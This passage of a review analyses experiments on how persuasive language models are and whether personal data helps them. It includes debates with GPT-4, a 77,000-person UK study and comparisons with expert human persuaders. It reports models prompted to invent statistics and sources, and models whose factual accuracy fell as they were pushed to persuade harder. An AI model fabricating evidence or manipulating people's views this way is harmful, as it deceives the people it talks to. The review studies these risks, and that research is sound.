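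Average agreement with the message's position, on a scale from 1 to 9, was 3.05 after targeted messages, 3.22 after generic ones and 2.95 after messages based on an inverted profile. The profile contained people's values and no demographics, so the result partly answers Teeny and Matz's objection. The evidence is weak, though. If the P-values are one-sided, as they appear to be, agreement after targeted messages could be anywhere from 6 points lower than after generic ones to about 1.5 points higher, on a 100-point scale.

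### A message or a conversation

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues report two experiments that used GPT-4 in May 2024. The first had 1,862 American participants and was about immigration, and the second had 1,819 and was about controversial social and political topics in schools. GPT-4 always argued against the view a person already held, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts had it argue for the same position to everyone, including people who already agreed. People with neutral views could get an argument for either side, but in the first experiment a programming error gave them all the pro-immigration argument.

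Each group had about 310 people, and there were two control groups per experiment:

| Group | What GPT-4 did | Knew the person's background |
|---|---|---|
| Generic message | Wrote one persuasive message | No |
| Microtargeted message | Wrote one message to suit the person, without mentioning their details | Yes |
| Direct persuasion | Argued its case in a six-turn conversation | Yes |
| Motivational interviewing | Asked questions for six turns and reflected the answers back, adding no arguments of its own | Yes |
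| Controls | Wrote a message, or chatted for six turns, about board games | No |

The microtargeted message tests the theory that arguments work better when they suit the listener's traits and values. The conversations test the elaboration likelihood model, on the assumption that people think harder about an argument when they have to respond to it. Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. It is meant to avoid the objections people often think of when a direct argument presents evidence against their views. Argyle and colleagues therefore expected motivational interviewing to work best, followed by direct persuasion, the microtargeted message and finally the generic one.

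The results did not follow that order. The generic message, the microtargeted message and direct persuasion moved attitudes by similar amounts on both topics. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect. The significant effects ranged from about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and people's willingness to vote for a candidate with the opposing view rose by similar amounts.

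Motivational interviewing is responsive in this report's sense, but here GPT-4 used it without presenting evidence and had only six turns to get people to persuade themselves. The conversations were generally short, which may be why direct persuasion in conversation did no better than a single message. A later study with about 77,000 participants, however, found conversation more persuasive than a static message.

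The experiments can't show whether personal data helps a model that is already talking to someone, because GPT-4 had the person's background in both kinds of conversation. Hackenburg and Margetts thought it plausible that it would, since a longer exchange gives the model more chances to use the data. Testing this requires comparing conversations with and without the data.

Argyle and colleagues also checked how GPT-4 had varied its texts from group to group. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and plotted the texts so that similar ones lay close together. The full texts from different groups formed separate clusters. The groups largely overlapped when another model first summarized each text's main argument in one sentence.

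This helped Argyle and colleagues, because the quality of the arguments was unlikely to explain any difference between groups, but it is a concern for a test of tailoring. In the dentist example, the persuader gains by talking about cost to one person and pain to another, whereas GPT-4 seems to have made roughly the same case to everybody and changed the presentation. One-sentence summaries are crude and may hide some real differences. Still, the result fits the second explanation better than the first, since a model that hardly varies its arguments can't benefit much from people's different responses to them.

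Finally, participants rated how reasonable their political opponents were and how much respect those opponents deserved. Effects on these ratings were smaller and less consistent than effects on policy views. Only the two kinds of conversation significantly increased tolerance, and only on the schools topic, even though messages on both topics had brought people closer to the other side's position. Argyle and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's messages about schools often included arguments for tolerance, in which case participants may just have been agreeing with those arguments.

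### How large a benefit the null results allow

Personalisation could still have a benefit too small for either team to detect. Across Hackenburg and Margetts' four issues, the interval for its effect has an upper limit of about 0.8 points, or 14% of the generic message's effect. Their experiment therefore rules out an average gain anything like the 70% from the video adverts, at least for GPT-4 with this prompt. It can't rule out large gains on particular issues. On digital privacy, the interval extends to 4 points, which would be an improvement of more than 60%.

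Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between groups. If they mean the usual 80% power, the 95% interval around a difference of zero would extend about 1 to 1.4 points either way. They conclude that any benefit from tailoring must be much smaller than persuasion researchers generally expect. But their messages had an effect of only 2.5 to 4 points, so tailoring could have made a message a quarter to a half more effective without their detecting it.

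The personalisation effect in the study of 77,000 people was 0.43 points, which would fit within both teams' intervals, so their null results are compatible with that small positive one.

Hackenburg and Margetts expected their result to be a lower bound on what language models can do with personal data, because later models would be more capable. Later models may well be better at guessing what suits a person, but they may also write better generic messages, and the personalisation effect grows only if targeted messages improve more than generic ones.

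### Studies that found an advantage

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky reported that personalised political adverts work better than non-personalised ones. They ran four studies in Britain, all based on openness to experience, the personality trait of seeking out new things. Two studies, with 440 and 804 participants, used real Facebook adverts that a language model had scored for how much they should appeal to open people. For the other two, with about 800 participants each, GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote such adverts into one version for people high in openness and another for people low in it.

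Participants rated the persuasiveness of ten adverts on a five-point scale and took a personality test. Mismatch was the gap between a person's openness and the advert's, in standard deviations. For each standard deviation of mismatch, ratings fell by 0.07 and 0.08 points for the real adverts, 0.01 for GPT-3's and 0.03 for ChatGPT's. The GPT-3 result was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.057).

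These numbers are small, and the ones for the real adverts and ChatGPT's may be less certain than they look. People rated each advert by answering six questions, and the statistical model seems to have counted each answer as separate evidence. The degrees of freedom reported for ChatGPT almost exactly match the total number of answers, 48,240 (804 people × 10 adverts × 6 questions). But someone who likes an advert will tend to answer all six questions favourably. The model adjusted for differences in how generous people were and how good the adverts were, but apparently not for a particular person liking a particular advert, which would make the intervals too narrow.

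The larger problem is that the ChatGPT study, like most of the Columbia sub-studies, had no generic advert for comparison. Participants saw a version written for open people or one written for less open people, but never the original. The matched adverts could therefore have done better only because the wrong version made the advert less persuasive, as with Hackenburg and Margetts' NATO messages, where accurately targeted messages were more persuasive than falsely targeted ones but less persuasive than generic ones.

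Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found a similar effect in three further studies, with 666, 432 and 669 participants. They again used real Facebook adverts and chose people from the top and bottom 30% for openness. Participants rated adverts that fitted their personality as more persuasive than those that didn't, and a pop-up warning about microtargeting made no meaningful difference. These studies also had no neutral advert and measured only ratings. Carrella and colleagues defend ratings with research on adverts against vaping, in which messages that people rated as more persuasive were followed by lower susceptibility to vaping much later. That research supports using ratings to compare messages, but it doesn't support the idea that a difference of a few hundredths of a point matters.

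In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford replots the data from an experiment on personalised political adverts to show the relative size of such effects. People differed greatly in how persuasive they found the adverts. The differences between adverts were smaller, but still much larger than the effect of personalising them. A campaign with a limited budget would probably gain more by finding a good advert than by personalising a mediocre one.

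Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, measured attitudes and found larger effects. GPT-4o discussed transgender rights with Americans for about six exchanges and framed its arguments around the moral values, such as fairness or loyalty, that each person had scored highest on in a questionnaire. The team randomly assigned 2,877 people to this conversation or to no conversation. Support for transgender rights rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the question, but much of the gain had disappeared a week later.

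Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of matching people's values from the effect of having a persuasive conversation. They found that attitudes tended to change more when GPT-4o's arguments matched a person's values more closely, but the researchers didn't randomly assign how close the match was. People who are already sympathetic may be easier to persuade and may also say more about their values, which would make those values easier for the model to match.

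## Live debates in which the model knew its opponent's background

GPT-4 had personal data in every persuasive conversation in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. The best-known experiment on personal data in conversation, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), varied whether the opponent had such data. In it, 900 Americans debated either GPT-4 or one another online, and some of the opponents received a short profile of the person they were debating.

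### How the debates worked

Participants first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. A program then paired each of them with an opponent and randomly chose a topic and who would argue for which side. The pair went through four timed stages:

| Stage | Time | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 1 minute | Rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, before learning which side they would argue |
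| Opening | 4 minutes | Made their main arguments |
| Rebuttal | 3 minutes | Answered the opponent's arguments |
| Conclusion | 3 minutes | Answered the rebuttal or repeated their first points |

After the debate, participants rated their agreement again. Salvi and colleagues reversed the scale where necessary so that a higher number always meant a view closer to the opponent's side.

The prompt limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage. In personalised debates, the prompt also included the participant's profile and an instruction to use it to choose more convincing arguments. Human opponents in personalised debates saw the same profile.

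The researchers asked 60 Americans to rate 60 propositions, then dropped those on which nearly everyone agreed and those that were hard to debate. They sorted the remaining 30 into three groups by how far people's opinions were from neutral. People had weak opinions on whether to keep the penny in circulation, moderate ones on animal experiments, and strong ones on race in college admissions. Two kinds of opponent, each with or without a profile, and three groups of topics made 12 combinations, with 50 debates in each.

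### What an 81% increase in the odds means

The most often quoted result is that GPT-4, when given its opponent's profile, had 81.2% higher odds than a human of bringing the opponent closer to its side. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the share of people who move closer rises by less than 81.2%. Suppose a third of people would finish at 4 or 5 on the scale after debating a human. Their odds are 0.5, and raising those by 81.2% gives 0.906, which is a probability of about 48%. An 81.2% increase in the share itself would have taken it from 33% to 60%.

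Salvi and colleagues also report that when personalised GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This is the same odds ratio expressed as a percentage (1.812 ÷ 2.812). In a simpler analysis, the difference was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 points out of 100 (95% interval 3 to 15).

Much of that difference arose because people who debated humans moved away from their opponent's side. An earlier version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives the raw averages for the first 820 participants. After debating a human who had no profile of them, people moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's side, perhaps because arguing their own side had persuaded them of it. After debating personalised GPT-4, they moved 0.14 points towards its side, equivalent to 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Everyone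 in the experiment took part in a debate, so there is no control group from which to calculate a persuasive effect.

### Beating a human and beating generic GPT-4

The profile's contribution depends on a different comparison from the one in the headline:

| Comparison | Change in the odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a profile against a human without one | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
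| GPT-4 without a profile against a human without one | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with a profile against a human without one | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 with a profile against GPT-4 without one | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% |

The 81.2% figure reflects both the profile and every other difference between GPT-4 and a person typing under a time limit. The 48.7% figure estimates the effect of personalisation alone, and the true effect could be zero.

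The original article reported this effect as statistically significant (P = 0.04) and concluded that personalised GPT-4 strongly outperformed the generic version. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) traced that P-value to a calculation error and replaced it with 0.07. They now say that this comparison alone can't establish an additional advantage from personalisation. The correction affects the wording more than the evidence, since P-values of 0.04 and 0.07 are not very different. The best estimate from these debates is still a sizeable benefit, but it is very uncertain.

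Other researchers have often mistaken the comparison with humans for a measure of the effect of personalisation. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, write that models were about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographic information. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published a month after the correction, cites the 81.2% figure as confirming how much personalisation matters.

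Personalised GPT-4's advantage over humans was significant on topics where opinions were weak or moderate, but not where they were strong (+64.2%, −14.7% to +216.1%). This is poor evidence that strong opinions protect people from persuasion, because the estimate for strong opinions is not much lower than the overall one and the groups were small. In Salvi and colleagues' preregistered analysis, which left out human debaters who had their opponents' profiles, the advantage was significant for all three groups of topics.

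### What humans and GPT-4 did with the profile

Human debaters did slightly worse with the profile than without it, though the difference could easily be due to chance. They had four minutes to read the profile, decide how to use it and type their opening argument. Even after the correction, Salvi and colleagues say that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a P-value of about 0.05 for the difference between the profile's effect on GPT-4's performance and its effect on humans', so the claim is plausible but not secure.

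GPT-4 used more logical and analytical language than the human debaters and relied more on facts. The humans wrote longer and more readable texts, told more stories, and appealed more to trust and to what they had in common with their opponent. Some of these differences reflect GPT-4's prompt, which required short answers and barred it from addressing its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first.

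The profile hardly changed GPT-4's style. The texts it wrote with and without personal data were similar in length, tone, readability and pronoun use. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the profile changed which issues GPT-4 raised. That would be the useful kind of tailoring, but they did not test this systematically. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, by contrast, GPT-4 mainly changed its presentation.

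### Invented statistics and personality scores

Timm and colleagues compared two persuasion techniques, using a profile of the opponent and making up evidence. They recruited 33 people, each of whom had four debates with GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, and read two prepared arguments, one by a human and one by the model. Few people have settled views on the topics, which included laboratory-grown meat and space tourism. In the debates, participants argued for their own opinion and went first in each of the three stages. They rated their agreement from 1 to 7 before and after.

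In every debate the prompt included the participant's rating and a short statement of their opinion, so even the simplest version could be responsive. The four versions differed in what else GPT-4o-mini received:

- In the simple debate, it had no further instructions.
- In the statistics debate, the prompt asked for realistic figures with sources and allowed the model to invent them. Nearly all the figures it gave were invented.
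- In the personalised debate, the prompt included the participant's age, gender, profession, education, the country where they had spent most time, and Big Five personality scores from a ten-item questionnaire.
- In the mixed debate, three copies of the model conferred privately. One suggested how to approach this person, another invented suitable statistics, and the last wrote the reply.

For example, one participant was a teacher who valued free expression. The first copy of the model suggested that she might fear that censorship would hinder critical thinking. The next copy made up a survey in which 62% of social media users said that moderation made discussion healthier. The reply to her presented moderation as a way to let everyone be heard, and cited the survey.

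| | Average change towards the model's or text's side (7-point scale) | People who moved that way |
|---|---|---|
| Simple debate | 0.78 | 42.7% |
| Invented statistics | 0.82 | 43.5% |
| Personal profile | 0.48 | 34.0% |
| Both, with private discussion | 1.15 | 51.0% |
| Argument written by a human | 0.83 | 32.1% |
| Argument written by the model | 0.72 | 45.9% |

Each average has a margin of error of about 0.46 points, so the ranking is very uncertain. The profile made the debate about 5 points out of 100 less persuasive than the simple version, with a rough interval from 16 points less to 6 points more. Timm and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o-mini used much of its personalised replies to sympathise with people and restate their opinions, so the profile may have left less room for facts.

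The headline result compares the mixed debate's 51% with the human text's 32%, but those conditions differ in author, format, personal data, invented evidence and private planning. The mixed debate moved people about 6 points further out of 100 than the simple debate, with a rough interval from −5 to 17. Even if that gain is real, the profile may not be the cause. No group had the three-copy discussion without personal data, and planning an argument before writing it could have helped on its own. Using a profile to decide which statistic to invent is still a reasonable idea, since it would combine tailoring with a message full of apparent evidence.

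### Why a debate might differ from a single message

The profile had no measurable benefit in the single messages of *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, but it might still help in a debate.

Knowing the opponent's background may have added nothing, because the difference could be due to chance. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, the changes in people's ratings had a standard deviation of about 30 points on a 100-point scale. With 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 groups, the usual formula shows that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of nearly 10 points or more. The estimated benefit of the profile is equivalent to only about 6 points. If the true benefit were 0.43 points, the pooled estimate from conversations with about 77,000 people, an experiment of this size would still produce an estimate of 6 points or more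 about one time in twenty. Such an overestimate is unlikely but plausible, especially for a result that became famous partly because it was large.

In a debate, a model that knows its opponent is an older Republican can also try an argument that should suit that person, see how they respond, and try another. But GPT-4 had only three turns of one or two sentences, probably less text in total than one of the 200-word messages. Salvi and colleagues asked for opinions only before and after the debate, so their data can't show whether the profile became more useful as the debate went on.

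In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked for people's opinions after every message in conversations where GPT-5 argued against those opinions. About half of the 84 people whose answers they grouped hardly moved. The rest moved substantially near the beginning, then drifted part of the way back. If this is typical, later turns add less than we would expect from giving a model repeated chances to persuade someone. But GPT-5 had no profiles of the people, so the experiment can't show how a profile would change the pattern.

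Finally, the adversarial setting might matter. People defending a position look for weaknesses in the other side's case, so an argument tailored to them may persuade them more than it would in a leaflet. But they may just as easily resist whatever the opponent says. Neither Salvi and colleagues nor Timm and colleagues compared debates with friendly conversations, so we can't tell from their data. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to a debate or an ordinary chat, and giving the model a profile in half of each.

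### Tests with other models

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of these debates with a 2026 model. Moore and colleagues reused Salvi and colleagues' propositions with GPT-5 and 32 participants. They found the model persuasive but did not vary personal data. In another condition, which they call personalised, participants chose a decision from their own lives as the topic, such as whether to leave a job, but the model received no profile of them.

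*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test with real people. Participants discussed a controversial topic for at least ten minutes and five messages with a GPT-4o chatbot that took the opposite view. A control group read a fixed statement instead. One version of the chatbot had a much richer profile of the participant than Salvi and colleagues' GPT-4 had, including a self-description, personality measures, answers to related survey questions and the participant's written opinion on the topic.

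On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by an average of 0.93 points with the personalised chatbot, 0.87 with the standard one and 0.75 after the statement. Neither chatbot's effect differed significantly from the statement's. Converted to a 100-point scale, the gap between the two chatbots is about 1.5 points, with a rough interval from −8 to 11. More turns and more data therefore did not produce a clear benefit. But the measure is a weak test of persuasion, because it counts a move away from the chatbot's position the same as a move towards it.

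Jiang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for its own position after each conversation. It had moved 1.48 points towards neutral or the other side when it had a profile of its opponent, and 1.19 points when it didn't. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that a model that knows more about someone may be more likely to agree with them, and so less persuasive.

Simulated debates give a much more favourable result. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could persuade simulated people. DeepSeek-V3.2 played each person from a written profile and also scored how persuasive the conversation had been. When the persuading models could read the profile and plan their approach, all ten scored higher, by 18% on average. Inaccurate profiles had little effect.

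The test favours personalisation because the simulated person's replies are based on the same profile the persuader is given. A persuader that has read the profile knows most of what will determine those replies, whereas age, party and education reveal much less about a real opponent. Han and colleagues compared simulated persuadees with five real people in 50 conversations, and the scores correlated moderately, at 0.45 to 0.50. That comparison did not test whether giving the model a real person's profile makes it more persuasive.

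## A study of 77,000 people: personal data, strategies and facts

The study of debates between people and GPT-4 was too small to detect a modest benefit from personal data. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments that together could detect a benefit of less than half a point, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Hackenburg and Margetts had earlier tested GPT-4's targeted messages, and several members of the new team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

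### How the conversations worked

The participants were 42,357 UK adults recruited through Prolific. Some joined more than one experiment, and the total of 76,977 counts them once for each.

Each participant received one of 707 political positions, on subjects such as housing, immigration and defence. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about it and explained their opinion in writing. Most then chatted with a language model that argued for the position, while a control group mostly chatted with a model about something non-political. The persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the statements again.

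For each persuasive conversation, a program randomly and independently chose the model, one of eight strategies, and whether the model would receive personal data. This let the team estimate the effect of each choice separately. The 19 models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025 and are now several generations old.

### Three ways of using personal data

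Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models personal data in three ways:

- They added the person's attitude score and written reasons to the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. About half of these examples included the person's attitude, written reasons and nine other facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion, and how important the issue was to them.
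- They trained a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies, on 56,283 conversations, so that it could predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest score. In half of the conversations, the reward model also used the person's attitude, reasons and other nine facts to score the replies.

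The next table gives the personalisation effect in each part of the study, in points out of 100. Models with no extra training could get the personal data only from the prompt.

| Experiment | Models | Extra training for persuasion | Effect of personal data (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, opening chat | Open models | None | +0.06 (−0.54 to 0.66) |
| First, opening chat | GPT-4o and two Qwen chat models | None | −0.06 (−0.77 to 0.65) |
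| First, second chat | GPT-4o | None | +0.62 (0.23 to 1.01) |
| Second | Llama 3.1 | None | +0.25 (−0.43 to 0.93) |
| Second | Llama 3.1 | Fine-tuning | +0.02 (−0.81 to 0.85) |
| Second | Llama 3.1 | Reward model | +0.89 (0.02 to 1.77) |
| Second | Llama 3.1 | Both | +0.94 (0.06 to 1.81) |
| Second | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | None | −0.20 (−1.55 to 1.16) |
| Second | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | Reward model | +0.78 (−0.60 to 2.17) |
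| Third | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 | None | +0.77 (0.12 to 1.42) |
| Third | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 | Reward model | +0.35 (−0.32 to 1.01) |

The average, which gives more weight to the more precise estimates, is 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64). Models without personal data had a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, so personal data made them about 5% more persuasive. None of the 11 estimates exceeds 1 point, although several of their intervals extend above that.

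The reward model seems to have made the best use of personal data with Llama, but this could easily be luck. The 11 estimates differ no more than expected by chance (the usual test statistic is 10 on 10 degrees of freedom). The study therefore gives no good reason to think that special training is a better way to use personal data than adding a few lines to the prompt.

Other changes to the models made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. The team estimates that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points.

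Hackenburg and colleagues take the small benefit as support for theories that people respond to messages in much the same way. But the models may have tailored badly, as GPT-4 may have done in its targeted messages. Poor data is a less convincing explanation here than it was for purely demographic profiles, because these models had each person's own reasons for their opinion. They had no personality scores, however, so the study doesn't test Teeny and Matz's suggestion that psychological data would work better.

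### Eight strategies

Each strategy prompt was based on an idea from research on political persuasion, except the basic prompt, which was just "Be as persuasive as you can". The table ranks the prompts by their average effect across all three experiments, compared with the basic prompt. The last column shows the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the third experiment.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Difference from basic prompt (95% interval) | Claims |
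|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present a lot of facts and evidence | +2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | 21.8 |
| Free choice | Use any, all or none of the other strategies | +1.37 (0.92 to 1.81) | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament | +1.26 (0.81 to 1.71) | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important people | +0.04 (−0.41 to 0.49) | 12.0 |
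| Basic | Be persuasive | – | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell personal experiences and compelling stories | −0.02 (−0.47 to 0.43) | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Present the position as fitting the person's moral values | −0.78 (−1.23 to −0.33) | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views at length before arguing | −1.53 (−1.97 to −1.09) | 2.4 |

The information prompt moved people 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. The gain from changing this one instruction was about five times the gain from personal data.

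Moral reframing and deep canvassing, the two strategies that depend most on the individual, did worse than using no strategy. In the third experiment, which used only commercial models, deep canvassing was 3.5 points less persuasive than the basic prompt. Motivational interviewing had a similarly weak result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, where GPT-4 also spent much of a short conversation asking questions. Human canvassers have had lasting success with deep canvassing on the doorstep, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results apply to these strategies only when language models use them.

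The free-choice prompt did worse than the information prompt even though it described the information strategy as one of the options. A model that always chose the best strategy for each person would have done at least as well, so these models evidently didn't. They also made only about half as many claims as when the prompt required facts.

The models seem to have followed their instructions. When GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations for signs of every strategy, each strategy scored highest in the conversations whose prompt asked for it. No humans checked these scores.

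### Whether the facts do the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the ranking to information density. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and the average of their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99 because there were only eight strategies to compare. Across every combination of model, training, strategy and personal data, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion, or 75% among the models that commercial developers had trained. These percentages describe differences between versions of the persuader, and do little to explain why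 one person changed their mind more than another who spoke to the same version.

This doesn't establish that the facts caused the persuasion. The program randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for facts may change other things too. It probably makes messages longer, for instance, and may make a model sound more expert. The slope of 0.30 would then partly measure the effects of length or apparent expertise.

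If each claim really added 0.30 points, several other results would be hard to explain:

- In the third experiment, the norms prompt led to 7.6 more claims per conversation than the basic prompt. It should have been 2.3 points more persuasive but was 0.9 points less persuasive.
- The reward model added 1.15 claims to Llama's conversations, which should have been worth about a third of a point. It made Llama 2.3 points more persuasive.
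- With the information prompt, Grok 3 made 35 claims per conversation and moved people 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved them 15.5.

The norms result suggests that the kind of fact matters. A model following that prompt presumably cites polls and endorsements, which show who agrees with a policy but not whether it works. The reward model probably selected replies that were better in ways a count of claims doesn't measure.

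There is still a good case that facts contribute to persuasion. Three very different changes, to the prompt, the reward model and the version of GPT-4o, each increased both the number of factual claims and persuasion. Persuasion also correlated closely with participants saying they had learned a lot from the conversation, although people may say this because they have just changed their mind. A better test would vary the number of facts while keeping length and style the same, or forbid factual claims altogether, as a later experiment did.

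### More claims and less accuracy

A search-enabled version of GPT-4o also scored each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Counting scores above 50 as accurate, 81% of all claims passed. The share was lower when the models used the information prompt, as these results from the third experiment show:

| Model | Claims, other prompts → information prompt | Persuasive effect | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
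| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 82% → 72% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 78% → 62% |
| Grok 3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 73% → 45% |

For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% while the number of claims tripled, so the number of inaccurate claims in a typical conversation rose from about two to more than ten. The direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages. In the second experiment, a few weeks earlier, GPT-4.5's accuracy figures were 70% and 56%, more than 10 points lower than in the third experiment.

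The inaccurate claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. In the second experiment, one group talked to a version of Llama 3.1 told to make information up. Its accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower than under the ordinary information prompt, and it was 0.7 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test because accuracy fell so little, but the result agrees with the statistics from the other conversations. Among versions that made the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive, and in the third experiment they were significantly less so.

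Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of giving so many facts. A model that has to produce 28 facts in nine minutes probably uses up the ones it can state reliably and then gives less reliable ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a persuader could achieve by combining the best model, prompt, training and use of personal data. They used a machine-learning program to predict, from these features alone, which 500 conversations would be most persuasive. People in those conversations moved 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average conversation. The models made an average of 22.5 claims in each of the 500, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

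### What a conversation adds to a message

The generic models in this study had no personal data, but unlike a leaflet, they could respond to what each person wrote. If someone said that a new housing estate would overload the local surgery, the model could talk about surgeries in its next message. The personalisation effect of 0.43 points therefore measures only what a profile adds when the model can already respond to the person, and excludes the value of responding.

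The profile may have added little to what a model could learn during the conversation. It included the person's reasons for their opinion, which people often give anyway when someone argues with them. A model with the profile knew those reasons from its first message, while a model without it might learn them by its second or third. The same profile could be more useful in a leaflet or an advert, where the persuader can't ask questions. Half of the single messages in the first experiment used the person's initial attitude, but the study's estimates of the personalisation effect cover only the conversations.

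The best evidence about the value of responding comes from comparing conversations with single messages of about 200 words by the same models:

| Model | Single message | Extra effect of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (first experiment) | 6.1 points | +2.9 points |
| GPT-4.5 (third experiment) | 6.9 points | +3.6 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the conversations as 41% and 52% more persuasive, though the extra effect for GPT-4o is nearer 48% of 6.1. Both differences are highly significant and about seven or eight times as large as the benefit of personal data. Argyle and colleagues, who studied far fewer people, found no advantage for conversation.

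Some of that extra effect may come from facts, since a conversation has room for more of them. This version of GPT-4o made only three or four claims in an average conversation. At the slope of 0.30 points per claim, those would account for only about 1 of the 2.9 points, even if its single message had contained none. GPT-4.5 made about ten, which would account for 3 of its 3.6 points, or less after subtracting the claims in its single message. These estimates are rough because the slope is not a reliable measure of cause, but they suggest that conversation has some advantage beyond the number of facts.

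That advantage could come from the model responding to what each person says. It could also come from people spending nine minutes on the subject instead of one or two, or paying more attention because they had to write replies. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one group an ordinary chat and another group the same number of messages, equally long and with as many facts, but written in reply to somebody else. If the ordinary chat was more persuasive, the difference would be due to responding to the person.

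A month later, much of conversation's advantage over a single message was gone. When the team contacted participants from the first experiment again, the effect of talking to GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of the single message from 6.1 points to 3.0. The true difference between them at that point could still be a point or two in either direction.

### Expert persuaders and a slower model

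If models are persuasive because they can access facts quickly, they should out-persuade people who are very good at arguing but have to type. Much of the same team tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared human persuaders with models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On political topics, the models all used the information strategy. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

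The human persuaders included people with a record of success. The "selected laypeople" were 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

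| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 selected laypeople | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The models beat every group, and no individual did better than the models' average once the team allowed for chance. The models' lead over the coached debaters was measured within one experiment. Measured the same way, their lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.

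In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. People who talked to Claude gave 21 pence more than a control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. Claude had instructions to use concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The effect on giving was no longer detectable four and a half months later. In the political experiments, the models' effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4.

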